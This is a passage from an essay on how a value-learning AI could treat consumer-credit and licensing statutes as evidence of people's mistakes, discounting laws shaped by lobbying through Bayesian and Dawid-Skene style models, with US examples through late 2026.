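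Gross, Kluender and colleagues (2021), in *The Economic Consequences of Bankruptcy Reform*, tested this by comparing people with different credit scores. The Act reduced the risk of filing more for some groups than for others, so if lenders passed on their savings, interest rates should have fallen more for the groups whose risk fell more. Rates in credit-card offers fell by 0.7 to 0.9 percentage points for each one-point drop in the risk of filing. A fuller model of lenders' costs gave a benchmark of 0.8 to 1.13 points. In an earlier draft, Gross and colleagues (2019) estimated that lenders passed on 60 to 75 percent of their savings to borrowers. The comparison assumes that rates for the groups would otherwise have moved together, as they had in the years before the Act.

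So cardholders gained something. Someone with a $5,000 balance, in a group whose bankruptcy risk fell by one percentage point, would save $35 to $45 a year. But people in financial trouble lost much of their protection. A hospital stay had raised an uninsured person's chance of bankruptcy by 1.5 percentage points before the Act, but raised it by only 0.4 points afterwards, although hospital stays were no cheaper.

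The Act also failed to single out the rich filers it was mainly aimed at. The bankruptcy rate fell by about half, but Gross and colleagues found no shift in the typical income of the neighbourhoods where filers lived. They would have expected a shift if the means test had mainly kept out the rich. If many of the people it deterred were patients with bills they couldn't pay, the fall in filings isn't evidence that the Act corrected their mistakes.

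### Car dealers and debit cards

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to supervise consumer lending. Congress barred it from regulating most car dealers, although dealers arrange many of the country's car loans. A lender quotes the dealer an interest rate, and the dealer can charge the buyer a higher rate and keep much of the difference. If a lender would accept 6 percent on a five-year loan of $20,000 and the dealer charges 8 percent, the buyer pays about $1,130 more. She may never find out, because federal law does not require the dealer to tell her the lender's rate.

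The National Automobile Dealers Association argued that its members had not caused the crisis, that they usually arranged loans without keeping them, and that the Federal Trade Commission and the states already supervised them. It also had members in nearly every congressional district, the same advantage Gerald Ford had noticed in the truckers. The Defense Department wanted the bureau to supervise dealers because of the car loans young soldiers were signing. But in May 2010 the Senate voted 60 to 30 to tell its negotiators to accept an exemption for dealers, and the final law included one.

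The bureau could still supervise the banks that bought the dealers' loans. In 2013 it warned those banks that markups might break the law if minority buyers paid more, but Congress cancelled this guidance in 2018. If a learner found detailed federal supervision of mortgages and none of dealers' markups, the dealers' political strength would explain the difference at least as well as the conclusion the learner might draw, that people handle car loans well.

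Another part of Dodd-Frank set merchants against banks. When a customer pays by debit card, her bank collects a fee that the shop ultimately pays. Retailers lobbied Congress to limit the fee, and Senator Richard Durbin sponsored the provision. From October 2011, the Federal Reserve limited large banks to 21 cents plus 0.05 percent of the purchase, with another cent for preventing fraud. On a $40 purchase, this reduced a typical fee from about 44 cents to 24. Retailers said the limit would lower prices for shoppers.

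Banks quickly removed rewards from debit cards, according to The Independent's *Trump announces 10 percent credit card cap as banks push back*. Vladimir Mukharlyamov and Natasha Sarin found that large banks also recovered some of their lost income by charging more for current accounts, and they found little sign that retailers had cut prices. But small price cuts spread over thousands of products are hard to detect, so shoppers may have gained more than the data show.

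Not every merchant gained either. Before the cap, the card networks charged less for small purchases. After it, they treated the legal maximum as the standard fee, so the charge on a $2 coffee rose from about 7 cents to about 22. In a 2014 survey by Zhu Wang and colleagues for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, more merchants reported higher debit costs than lower ones. Merchants whose costs rose were more likely to change their prices.

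The fee cap is hardly evidence that customers made a mistake. They never saw the fee or chose its size, so a learner can't infer from the cap whether they were right to use their cards.

### A rate cap for soldiers

The Defense Department had had more success against payday lenders. In August 2006 it reported to Congress that expensive loans were harming soldiers' readiness and morale, and that soldiers could lose their security clearances because of debt. Steven Graves and Christopher Peterson had already shown that payday lenders clustered around military bases. That October, Congress passed the Military Lending Act over lenders' opposition, as part of a larger defence bill. The Act forbids lenders to charge active-duty service members or their dependants more than 36 percent a year, including most fees. This limits the charge on a two-week, $300 payday loan to about $4, compared with the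 $45 a typical lender would charge.

At first the Defense Department applied the limit only to short payday loans, some loans secured by cars, and advances on tax refunds. Lenders could avoid it by changing the length or form of a loan, and in 2015 the department extended the rules to most other consumer credit. A learner that treated the 2007 rules as evidence of mistakes would have concluded that a soldier was mistaken to take out a 91-day payday loan but not a 92-day one.

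Researchers disagree about how much the payday loans had hurt service members. Scott Carrell and Jonathan Zinman compared Air Force personnel in states that allowed the loans with those in states that didn't, and reported in 2014 that access worsened job performance and made people less likely to re-enlist. Susan Carter and William Skimmyhorn studied the Army and in 2017 reported few harmful effects, even when they used the Act itself to estimate them. The two services recruit and train different people, so both results could be right, but the Army result weakens the case that Congress had found a common and harmful mistake.

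The Defense Department was also the borrowers' employer. Like the railways that had supported the small loan law, it stood to lose when its workers got into debt with lenders. Its report gave Congress a reason to protect soldiers that did not apply to civilians. If an expensive loan is a mistake for a soldier, it is probably a mistake for a civilian too. But if Congress was mainly concerned with military readiness, the Act protects the department and the public as well as the borrower, and only part of it concerns the borrower's judgment.

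Reformers later tried to extend the limit to everyone. The Veterans and Consumers Fair Credit Act, introduced in 2021, would have capped interest rates on consumer loans at 36 percent, but it did not pass, according to Bankrate's *President Trump wants to cap credit card interest rates at 10 percent* (2025).

### Disclosure instead of limits

The Truth in Lending Act of 1968 requires lenders to state the cost of a loan in dollars and as an annual rate, but it doesn't limit either number. Senator Paul Douglas introduced the first version in 1960, and lenders and retailers resisted it for eight years, so they must have thought disclosure could hurt them. But when legislators are considering a cap, the industry may prefer disclosure, because a disclosure law lets a lender charge 300 percent as long as it states the rate.

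The Russell Sage Foundation had made a similar exchange, offering lenders a high rate ceiling in return for clear terms. Carruthers and colleagues see the Foundation's influence in the 1968 Act, which kept the emphasis on clear terms but imposed no general ceiling. State caps became much less effective after the Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that a national bank could charge out-of-state customers any rate its home state allowed. Banks could then serve the whole country from a state with high limits.

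Disclosure can still help borrowers, depending on what information it includes. In an experiment reported in a 2011 article, Marianne Bertrand and Adair Morse had payday lenders give some customers information about the cost of their loans. Customers who saw how the fees would add up in dollars over several months borrowed about 11 percent less. These borrowers were already entitled to see the annual rate, but some had evidently not translated it into the sum they would pay. If a value learner assumes from a disclosure law that borrowers knew the price, it may mistake confusion for preference.

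The political scientist Mallory SoRelle argues in *Democracy Declined* (2020) that this approach also weakened borrowers politically. After the New Deal, she explains, American governments relied on consumer credit to support growth, so they chose disclosure over rules that might restrict lending. Disclosure makes a loan look like a private matter between a company and a customer who has had fair warning. A borrower in trouble is then likely to blame herself or complain to the lender, and less likely to think the government should change the rules. Consumer advocates could still lobby officials, but they could mobilize few borrowers to support them.

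A simpler explanation, from Olson's theory, is that borrowers would have stayed unorganized under any law because they are a diffuse interest. SoRelle's surveys, in which people directed complaints mainly at lenders, fit both accounts. Her account adds that choosing disclosure early makes later limits less likely. If she is right, borrowers' silence about high rates partly reflects past legislation, and a learner should not take it as a sign that they are content.

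### The bureau and the card-rate cap in late 2026

Critics of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau say it exceeds its powers and punishes small lenders, while its defenders point to the $19.7 billion it reported returning to consumers by January 2025. KIOS's *1 year into Trump's second term, a consumer watchdog agency* (2026) reports that the Trump administration told staff to stop work in February 2025 and later tried to dismiss about 1,400 of them. In July 2025, Congress cut the agency's budget nearly in half.

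The courts have kept the CFPB open. In June 2026 an appeals court blocked a revised plan to cut its staff immediately by about two-thirds (Cai, 2026, *Federal court blocks Trump from enacting new plans to slash consumer watchdog*). On September 28 a judge ruled that the administration's attempt to halt the bureau's funding was unlawful and unconstitutional (Berry, 2026, *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding*). Two other judges had made similar decisions. One of the plaintiffs, the National Community Reinvestment Coalition, had won in March (NCRC, 2026, *A Win for Consumers*). With fewer staff and less money, the bureau is likely to bring fewer cases even if lenders behave no better. A learner that counted enforcement actions could mistake the drop for an improvement in lending.

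Trump has meanwhile supported a limit that lenders oppose. Senators Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley introduced a bill in February 2025 to cap credit-card interest at 10 percent until 2031, and in January 2026 Trump called for a one-year cap at the same rate. Cohen reports in *Trump's call to cap credit card interest rates has not become law* that the bill was still in committee in November 2026. The average rate on cards that charged interest was 22.36 percent in August 2026. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and Warren, who expects to chair the Senate Banking Committee, says she has a bill ready. Democrats would still need some Republican votes to overcome a Senate filibuster.

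The American Bankers Association, the Bank Policy Institute and the Consumer Bankers Association campaigned against the cap, as The New York Sun reported in *President Trump Proposes One-Year 10 Percent Cap on Credit Card Interest Rates*. Credit union groups had already joined banks in opposing the Senate bill. The bankers predicted, in an analysis summarized in ABA Banking Journal's *ABA research* (2026), that between 137 and 159 million people would lose the use of their cards. Researchers at Vanderbilt University, led by a former official of the bureau, estimated that cardholders would save about $100 billion a year in interest. They also expected people with credit scores of 760 or below to lose about $27 billion in rewards, according to Money Talks News' *Congress May Cap Your Card Rate at 10%*.

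Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia have less at stake than the bankers. Their model, as reported in Conservative Free Press' *Bipartisan Blitz Targets 22% Card Gouging*, predicts that lenders would cut high-risk borrowers' credit limits by 25 to 31 percent. These borrowers would have less debt and default less often, but the economists judged them worse off overall because they could borrow less. That judgment depends on how well people use the credit they would lose, which is what a value learner would be trying to infer from the law.

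### What blocked rules leave out

*A new bill would cap credit card interest rates at 10%*, from NBC Los Angeles, reports a survey in which 77 percent of Americans supported limiting card rates. Nay expected legislators to have already taken such polls into account, but there is no general cap in statute. Bank lobbying may have led legislators to ignore the public, or they may have concluded that the public was wrong about a cap's effects. Bankrate analyst Ted Rossman gave both reasons for doubting that the 10 percent cap bill would pass, saying that "the financial lobby is strong" and that the cap would have major unintended consequences for consumers.

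When a lobby blocks a rule, the learner loses a label. Lenders have the most reason to defend the practices that earn them the most, and some of those earnings come from borrowers' mistakes. The labels therefore don't go missing at random, and reading more statutes won't necessarily make up for the loss. Suppose one practice earns lenders $5 million a year from such mistakes and another earns them $5 billion. Lenders could spend $100 million a year to prevent a ban on the second and still come out far ahead, but spending that much to defend the first would cost more than it earns. Unless reformers pushed equally hard for the second ban, the law might forbid the small abuse and permit the large one. A learner would then conclude that borrowers make only minor mistakes.

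Failed bills could show a learner where some of the gaps are. Hawley proposed an 18 percent cap on card rates in 2023, and Sanders proposed 15 percent in 2019. But introducing a bill is easy for a senator, and most bills fail whether or not anyone lobbies against them. Exemptions are more informative because they show that legislators approved a general rule and then excluded somebody from it. From the car dealers' exemption, a learner can infer that Congress thought consumer lending needed a supervisor and that dealers had the political strength to avoid this one. But it can't infer whether car buyers were making a mistake without knowing how many of them would have refused the 8 percent loan if they had seen the lender's offer of 6 percent.

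## What an interested origin does to a law's value as evidence

Doctors campaigned to license midwives, and dairy farmers campaigned to tax margarine. Both groups wanted to hold back a competitor, but only the midwife laws clearly helped consumers. A value learner could not have told from their sponsors alone which laws to trust.

A value learner could discard any law whose sponsors stood to profit. It could ignore origins and trust every law equally, reasoning that a claim's truth doesn't depend on who makes it. Or it could keep every law as evidence but weight each one according to its origin.

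### Where the genetic fallacy applies

The genetic fallacy is judging a claim by its origin instead of its content. *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (Klement 2002) gives the example of a politician who takes a position on gun control only because a study showed that her constituents wouldn't elect her otherwise. Her motive doesn't make the position wrong, just as her courage wouldn't make it right if it had cost her campaign money. The philosopher Maarten Boudry describes a real case in which Western countries were considering smoking bans and the tobacco industry pointed out that Nazi Germany had campaigned against smoking first, which has no bearing on whether smoke harms bystanders.

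A learner would commit this fallacy if it concluded that buying margarine was sensible because dairy farmers had wanted to stop it. But Klement argues that origins are sometimes relevant. A belief produced by a reliable process, such as looking at a cat from a few feet away in daylight, is probably true. A belief produced by a random process, such as asking a magic eight-ball (a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions), may still be true, since the toy is right half the time. Only an "anti-reliable" process, one that is wrong more often than right, would give someone reason to believe the opposite, and Klement thinks such processes are rare.

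A learner that uses a statute as a mistake label is already relying on an assumption about the law's origin. It believes that a seventh payday loan renewal is a mistake because Missouri's legislators forbade it, and it assumes they did so because they saw borrowers choosing badly. Klement points out that a better explanation of how the belief arose is a fair reply to this kind of argument. If lenders and their critics merely compromised on six renewals, the learner loses its reason to think the seventh is a mistake, without gaining any reason to think it is sound.

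Lawyers often reason from origins too. The legal scholar Charles Barzun argues that history is properly relevant under at least three models of legal reasoning. One is reasoning by authority, in which a judge follows a rule because of who made it.

A sponsor's motives don't affect evidence that comes from outside the legislature. Maternal deaths would have fallen just as much under the midwife laws if the doctors had campaigned out of kindness. Their motives therefore add little information for a learner that has the death rates. A law's origin matters mainly when the learner has little other evidence.

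### The same law from three legislatures

Bayes' rule shows how much difference the origin makes. If M means that a type of choice is a mistake and L means that a legislature has restricted it, then

P(M | L) = P(L | M) · P(M) / [P(L | M) · P(M) + P(L | not M) · P(not M)]

Suppose the learner initially thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a certain type of choice is a mistake. It then learns whether a law prohibits that choice. The table gives its new estimate in each case for three kinds of legislature. The chances of passing a law are illustrative, not measured.

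| Legislature | Chance of a law if the choice is a mistake | Chance of a law if it isn't | Estimate after finding a law | Estimate after finding no law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 60% | 10% | 72% | 16% |
| Facing a strong sponsor who profits | 80% | 60% | 36% | 18% |
| Facing a strong opponent | 20% | 1% | 90% | 26% |

These estimates come from a hypothetical set of 1,000 types of choice, 300 of which are mistakes. The impartial legislature overlooks some mistakes and occasionally overreacts, so it restricts 180 of the mistakes and 70 of the 700 sound choices. Of its 250 laws, 180, or 72 percent, restrict actual mistakes.

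A strong sponsor gets far more laws passed, whether or not anyone is choosing badly. Real victims make its campaign only a little easier, so it obtains laws against 240 of the mistakes but also against 420 of the sound choices. A law passed under these conditions raises the learner's estimate that the choice is a mistake from 30 percent to only 36 percent. A strong opponent blocks nearly all laws, but 60 of the 67 that pass target real mistakes.

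The size of each change depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the law is if the choice is a mistake than if it isn't. The ratio is 6 for the impartial legislature, about 1.3 for the one with the sponsor, and 20 for the one with the opponent. The legislature with the sponsor passes the most laws, but each of its laws provides the least evidence of a mistake.

A learner that ignored origins and applied the 72 percent figure to the sponsor's 660 laws would expect about 475 of them to be right, when only 240 are. Discarding those laws would cause a smaller error, leaving the estimate at 30 percent instead of 36. But the learner would also lose the evidence from bills that fail despite a strong sponsor, which lowers the estimate to 18 percent.

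When there is no law, the opponent matters most. The impartial legislature leaves 750 choices unrestricted, of which 120 (16 percent) are mistakes, so the absence of a law is fairly good evidence that a choice is sound. The legislature with a strong opponent leaves 933 unrestricted, of which 240 are mistakes. Here the absence of a law lowers the estimated chance of a mistake only from 30 percent to 26, because the legislature would probably not have restricted the choice even if it were a mistake.

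Research on state legislatures suggests that opponents do create gaps of this kind. *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?* (Butler and Miller, 2022) used records of the positions that organized groups took on bills in Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin. Lobbying predicted what happened to a bill, especially when groups lobbied against it. It didn't win votes on the committees that handled the bills, but it strongly predicted which bills reached the agenda. Groups might have opposed bills that were going to fail anyway, so the pattern doesn't prove that lobbying killed those bills. Still, a learner that looked only at recorded votes would miss any bill that opponents had kept off the agenda.

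### Laws that passed against opposition

The 90 percent figure reflects a general point about biased advice. In a 1985 model, the political scientist Randall Calvert showed that a biased adviser can be more useful than a neutral one. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) applies this model to foreign policy. If an adviser who usually favours a policy warns against it, the warning is especially informative because nobody expected it. Likewise, a law is more informative if the legislature had strong reasons not to pass it.

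Knight and Chiang (2008), in *Media Bias and Influence*, worked out the size of this effect for newspapers that endorse presidential candidates. In their model, a newspaper receives an imperfect signal of how good the Democrat is compared with the Republican. It endorses the Democrat if the signal exceeds a threshold, p, which is higher for papers that lean to the right. A reader who knows the paper's leaning should then raise her opinion of the Democrat in proportion to

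λ(p) = φ(p) / [1 − Φ(p)]

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution of the standard normal curve. For a left-leaning paper with p = −1, λ is 0.29. For a neutral paper it is 0.80, and for a right-leaning paper with p = 1 it is 1.53. The right-leaning paper's endorsement of the Democrat should therefore count for more than five times as much as the left-leaning paper's. If the right-leaning paper endorses the Republican, as everyone expected, the reader should change her mind by only 0.29 in the other direction.

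Knight and Chiang tested the model on 32,014 newspaper readers surveyed around the 2000 and 2004 elections, comparing readers before and after their papers' endorsements. Endorsements increased support for the recommended candidate, but those from extremely biased papers had little or no effect. So ordinary readers seem to weigh sources roughly as they should under the model.

A legislature resembles one of these newspapers if it restricts a choice whenever the evidence of harm exceeds some threshold, which sponsors lower and opponents raise. But the comparison assumes that only strong evidence can overcome opposition. A scandal can also overcome it, as when the news that General Motors had hired detectives to investigate Ralph Nader helped his campaign for car safety. So can a rival lobby. Banks lost to retailers over debit-card fees, and lenders lost to the Defense Department over the Military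 Lending Act.

The learner's estimate is very sensitive to such exceptions. If the chance of a needless law getting past the opponent were 5 percent instead of 1 percent, the estimate after finding a law would be 63 percent instead of 90 percent. The learner would have trouble telling whether the chance is 1 percent or 5 percent, because few laws pass against strong opposition, and even fewer of those are needless.

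### What interested parties know

Distrusting a law because its sponsors profited from it has a drawback, since they may know more about the problem than anyone else. Electricians see the last handyman's work when they open up walls. Payday lenders know how many customers came back after promising themselves that they wouldn't. A homeowner whose bad wiring hasn't yet caught fire knows none of this. If legislators refused to listen to anyone with a stake in the matter, they would hear mostly from people who lack this knowledge.

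Potters and van Winden (1992), in *Lobbying and asymmetric information*, asked when a policymaker can learn from a group whose aims partly conflict with her own. In their model, she knows the group may lie or conceal facts. They show that she can learn from the group's lobbying only if the group bears a cost to lobby and its preferences "carry information in the 'right direction'".

Suppose an electricians' association would have to spend $2 million campaigning for a licensing law. If dangerous wiring is common, frightened customers are putting off electrical work, and a law that restored their confidence would earn the electricians $3 million. If dangerous wiring is rare, the law would earn them only $1 million. The association will campaign only if dangerous wiring is common, so a legislator can learn from the campaign even if she doesn't trust the association's claims. If the campaign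 cost only $500,000, the association would run it either way, and she would learn nothing from it about the danger.

A group may also want a law more when consumers are choosing well. Suppose teeth-whitening kiosks take customers from dentists, and good kiosks take more than bad ones. A ban might then earn the dentists $3 million if the kiosks are good and $1 million if they are bad. A $2 million campaign for the ban would be worthwhile only if the kiosks were good, so it would suggest that customers had been choosing well. The dentists would be an anti-reliable source in Klement's sense. If the sponsor's two chances in the table were swapped, a law would lower the learner's estimate from 30 percent to 24. Anti-reliable sources may be less rare in politics than Klement thinks they are elsewhere, because sellers have most to fear from a cheap substitute that works.

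Even costly lobbying may reveal only part of what an interest group knows. *A correction to Potters and van Winden (1992)* (Weinreb and Ricart-Huguet, 2014) proves that the original article missed this possible outcome, which may arise when lobbying costs a moderate amount and the policymaker already leans towards the group's proposal.

A claim is also more credible if legislators can check it. *Lobbying When the Decisionmaker Can Acquire Independent Information* (Rasmusen, 1993) models politicians who can investigate for themselves, at some cost. Suppose a false claim gains a lobbyist $1 million if nobody checks it and costs her $3 million in lost trust if someone does. Lying pays unless legislators check at least a quarter of the time. But if lobbyists never lied, legislators would have no reason to check and lying would pay again, so some false claims succeed. An association's claim about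 the number of electrical fires is fairly easy to check against insurance records. Its claim that customers undervalue training, which a mistake label depends on, is much harder to check.

An organized opponent can do some of the checking. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) considers groups that can hide facts but can't invent them. A shrewd official who knows what facts a group might have, and what it wants, may not need to hear from anyone else. If the electricians produce no fire records, she can assume that the records don't help them. Hearing from several groups is not generally enough for a less shrewd or less informed official, but it can be if the groups' interests are sufficiently opposed, because one will reveal what another hides. Licensing hearings often lack such an opponent because customers rarely organize.

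Legislators may distrust lobbyists without being taught to. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four experiments in two state legislatures. In one, a lobbyist for veterans and a nonpartisan legislative staffer gave the same facts about bills to different, randomly chosen legislators. The lobbyist's briefings lowered support for the bills by an estimated 1.2 percentage points, and the staffer's raised it by 4.0. Neither estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero, so the experiment only weakly supports the paper's conclusion that the staffer was more credible, although an earlier experiment with the same staffer had found a clear effect. The other three experiments, in which lobbyists sent legislators information about education funding, found no effect.

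If legislators already discount what lobbyists tell them, a learner could discount sponsored laws too heavily. Even a very biased sponsor may get few needless laws passed, because legislators don't believe it. So the learner needs to know how often the legislature passes needless laws when such a sponsor asks for them.

However, lobbying may mainly help legislators who already agree with a group, rather than persuade those who don't. Hall and Deardorff (2006) describe it as a subsidy of research and labour to these allies. On this view, a well-funded group can help its allies pass a law without changing anybody's mind. The law would then partly reflect which legislators had the most help, which may have little to do with whether customers were choosing badly.

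### Reading a statute by provision

Camp and colleagues ran all four of their experiments after legislators had largely settled the bills' contents. They suggest that lobbyists may have more influence earlier, when legislators are drafting and amending. The political scientist Roel Bos notes that groups help write bills, or supply complete model bills, before they lobby over passage. Scholars Strategy Network's *How Do Lobbyists Influence Bills in State Legislatures?* describes "constructive lobbying", in which a lobbyist who dislikes a bill offers to support a modified version instead of trying to defeat it. One statute can therefore contain provisions with different origins, and a learner that gave the whole statute a single weight would misjudge some of them.

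Suppose a state passes a law whose stated aim is to prevent electrical fires by stopping people from hiring untrained workers for dangerous jobs. Even without lobbying, legislators would have passed a rule about rewiring houses. But the electricians' association persuaded them to extend the law to doorbells, and home builders, who had fought the bill, got an exemption for new houses.

If the learner applies the earlier table to each provision, it should be 72 percent confident that hiring an untrained person to rewire a house is a mistake, but only 36 percent confident that hiring one for doorbell work is. The builders' opposition explains why there is no rule for wiring in new houses, so the estimate there should be 26 percent instead of 16. All three estimates start from 30 percent, but the starting point for doorbells should probably be lower because they usually run on low voltage.

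The stated aim is the easiest part of a statute to fake, because any sponsor can write a worthy purpose into the opening lines. The statute's scope can show whether the aim was sincere. An association that cared only about fires would have little reason to ask for the law to cover doorbells. New York's chatbot bill raises a similar doubt by including surveyors. An exemption, such as the one car dealers won from federal supervision, need not cast doubt on the rest of the law.

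It is sometimes possible to find out who wrote a provision. In research described in an Independent Institute review, the political scientist Amy McKay used plagiarism-detection software to compare lobby groups' suggested wording with the text of bills. A match shows where the words came from, but not whether legislators would have written something similar anyway.

Provisions can also depend on one another. Small-loan lenders consented to a ban on extra fees in return for a high rate ceiling. Their consent shows only that they preferred the whole bargain to no law. So even though the ban cost them money, a learner can't treat their consent as an admission that the fees were harming borrowers.

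## How a value learner could discount politically produced labels

The figures used so far for how often legislatures restrict mistakes, and how often they restrict sound choices, are invented. To discount real statutes, a value learner would have to estimate these figures from the laws themselves, without knowing which choices are mistakes. Statisticians have met the same difficulty in medicine, where doctors disagree about a patient and nobody has the right answer to check them against.

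### Grading doctors without an answer key

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate the error rates of observers, such as doctors assessing patients, even when the true answers are unknown. Toloka's *crowdkit.aggregation.classification.dawid skene.DawidSkene*, the manual for a data-labelling program, describes the algorithm's two alternating steps, which repeat until the estimates stabilize. The first step estimates the true answer for each patient, giving more weight to doctors with low estimated error rates. The second re-estimates each doctor's error rate by comparing her answers with those estimates.

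Suppose three doctors judge the same patients independently, and each is as likely to miss an illness as to see one that isn't there. Two doctors agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if they are right with probabilities p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub>,

2 × (rate of agreement) − 1 = (2p<sub>1</sub> − 1)(2p<sub>2</sub> − 1)

If Alice and Ben agree on 82 percent of patients, and Carol agrees with each of them on 58 percent, the equations have a solution in which Alice and Ben are right 90 percent of the time and Carol 60 percent. The only other solution is that Alice and Ben are right 10 percent of the time and Carol 40 percent. We reject it because we assume doctors are usually right, but nothing in the patients' records rules it out.

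A learner could apply Dawid and Skene's model of medical diagnosis by treating each type of choice as a patient, each state legislature as a doctor, and each law as a diagnosis that the choice is a mistake. But the model gives each doctor fixed error rates, and a legislature's errors depend on who is lobbying it. The same legislators might judge diet pills carefully and defer to dentists on teeth whitening.

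### Adding the lobbies

The learner can allow for this with a model in which the chance of a law depends on both the choice and the lobbying:

P(law on practice i in state j) = σ(a + b·m<sub>i</sub> + c·z<sub>ij</sub>)

Here m<sub>i</sub>, which the learner can't observe, is 1 if the practice is a mistake and 0 if it isn't. The net strength of interested sponsors, z<sub>ij</sub>, is positive where the sellers who want the law are stronger than those who oppose it, and negative where they are weaker. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>) turns any number into a probability. The constant a sets how often legislatures restrict sound choices when nobody lobbies, b measures how much they respond to mistakes, and c measures how much they respond to sponsors.

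To discount a law, the learner infers m<sub>i</sub> after allowing for c·z<sub>ij</sub>. The table shows the results for a = −2, b = 2 and c = 2, starting from a 30 percent chance that the practice is a mistake.

| Net strength of sponsors | Chance of a law if the practice is a mistake | Chance of a law if it isn't | Estimate after finding a law | Estimate after finding no law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
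| −1 | 12% | 2% | 74% | 28% |
| 0 | 50% | 12% | 64% | 20% |
| +1 | 88% | 50% | 43% | 9% |

The learner can do better than counting laws when it combines evidence from several states. Suppose three of six states forbid hiring an unlicensed florist, and three forbid a certain kind of insurance. Florists are well organized (z = 1) in the three states that restrict them and unorganized (z = 0) in the other three. Nobody lobbies about the insurance in any state. A learner that only counted laws would treat the two practices alike. In the model, lobbying alone would produce this pattern of florist laws, so the estimated probability that hiring an unlicensed florist is a mistake stays at 30 percent. The estimate for the insurance rises to 85 percent.

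Like the doctors' records, the statutes fit an inverted solution. If the learner relabels every mistake as a sound choice and every sound choice as a mistake, reverses the sign of b and replaces a with a + b, the model predicts exactly the same laws. Legislatures would then tend to restrict sound choices and leave mistakes alone. Armstrong and Mindermann found the same symmetry in individual behaviour, which also fits a reversed planner with a reversed reward. Someone has to exclude the inverted solution by telling the learner that b is positive, meaning that legislators are more likely to restrict a mistake than a sound choice.

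### What differences between states can reveal

The learner can estimate c by comparing states with and without an organized sponsor. Suppose 50 percent of the states without one restrict some practice, and 88 percent of the states with one do. The odds of a law are 1 to 1 in the first group and about 7.4 to 1 in the second. The natural logarithms of these odds are 0 and about 2, so c is about 2. The learner doesn't need to know whether the practice is a mistake, because a + b·m<sub>i</sub> is the same in both groups and cancels out.

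Comparing states can help a value learner discount politically produced labels if the psychology of a choice varies little between states while the lobbies vary a lot. For example, people in Wisconsin were presumably no worse than people in other states at choosing between butter and margarine, but Wisconsin had far more dairy farmers. Its long resistance to yellow margarine is therefore better evidence of the farmers' influence than of consumers' mistakes.

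For other practices, whatever strengthens the lobby may also make mistakes more likely, as Law and Kim's argument about cities suggests. If the learner attributed the whole difference between urban and rural states to lobbying, it would set c too high and discount some laws that protected people.

Lobbying can also respond to the mistakes. An electricians' association may campaign hardest where bad wiring has caused the most fires. Subtracting the effect of its campaign would then remove some of the evidence about fires. The learner could reduce this problem by measuring a lobby's capacity instead of its activity, for example by counting the electricians in the state some years before anyone proposed the bill. Measuring capacity after the law passed would create a different problem, because a licensing law can enrich the association that obtained it.

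A harder problem is anything that affects every state alike. A national prejudice against moneylenders would produce laws against payday loans everywhere, including states with no interested sponsor. So would a trade association that was equally strong in all fifty capitals. The model needs another term, s<sub>i</sub>, for such shared causes:

P(law on practice i in state j) = σ(a + b·m<sub>i</sub> + s<sub>i</sub> + c·z<sub>ij</sub>)

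The learner can estimate the sum b·m<sub>i</sub> + s<sub>i</sub> from the laws, but not how much each part contributes. Suppose half of the states without a lobby restrict a practice. If s<sub>i</sub> varies between practices with a standard deviation of 1, the learner's probability that the practice is a mistake can rise from 30 percent to 76 percent. If the standard deviation is 2, it can reach only 41 percent. Data from a thousand more states would not raise it further, because the same prejudice would affect them all.

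### Anchor labels

An anchor label is a mistake label established without using legislation. A learner can use anchor labels to calibrate the labels it takes from statutes. An anchor label might come from an experiment, a survey of foresight like the one in Indiana, or a record of outcomes. Suppose researchers have established that twenty types of choice are mistakes and twenty are sound. If states without lobbies restrict about half of the mistakes and about an eighth of the sound choices, b is about 2. If they restrict both kinds equally often, b is zero, and the learner should stop using statutes as mistake labels. The anchors also show how much s<sub>i</sub> varies, because without that variation, states without lobbies would restrict all twenty known mistakes at about the same rate.

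Forty anchors in fifty states would give the learner 2,000 decisions to examine, but the effective sample size for estimating b would be closer to forty, because all fifty decisions on a practice share its s<sub>i</sub>.

Whoever chooses the anchors makes a normative assumption. Almost anyone would say that the new payday borrowers in Indiana were wrong about their future borrowing, but the experienced ones foresaw theirs and still wanted to borrow less. An experienced borrower's renewal is an anchor for a mistake if the learner's designers think a person's long-run wishes are her real ones, but an anchor for a sound choice if they think only false beliefs can make a choice mistaken. Limits on renewals would look like good lawmaking with the first set of anchors and like meddling with the second.

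Legislators may also have read the research that produced the anchors. Acting after a convincing study of payday loans shows that a legislature can respond to published evidence, but not that it can recognize a mistake nobody has studied. Calibrating on well-studied practices could therefore make b too high for unstudied ones, where a learner would most need statutes. A cautious designer would use only studies published after the laws, which legislators could not have relied on.

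### Thirty copies of one bill

The model also assumes that, once the learner has allowed for mistakes, shared causes and lobbying, each state decides independently. Legislatures often copy each other instead, as they did with the Kansas blue sky law. Suppose thirty states adopt the same model act, written by a trade association, and each adoption has a likelihood ratio of 4/3. If the learner treats the adoptions as independent, it will multiply the ratios:

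(4/3)<sup>30</sup> ≈ 5,600

If a value learner starts with a 30 percent probability that a consumer choice is a mistake, and treats thirty states' statutes against it as independent evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 4/3, its estimate will rise to 99.96 percent. If only the first state looked at the evidence and the others copied it, the combined ratio is still 4/3 and the estimate should be 36 percent. If five of the thirty states investigated for themselves, the combined ratio is about 4.2 and the estimate should be 64 percent.

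An algorithm that rewards agreement makes this worse. Suppose Alice and Ben each judge 60 percent of patients correctly, but Ben copies Alice. Carol is equally accurate but works independently. Alice and Ben agree on every patient, and Carol agrees with them on 52 percent. The equation for independent doctors then implies that Alice and Ben are always right and Carol is right only 52 percent of the time. The learner would trust Alice and Ben completely and Carol hardly at all, even though only Carol provides a second independent opinion.

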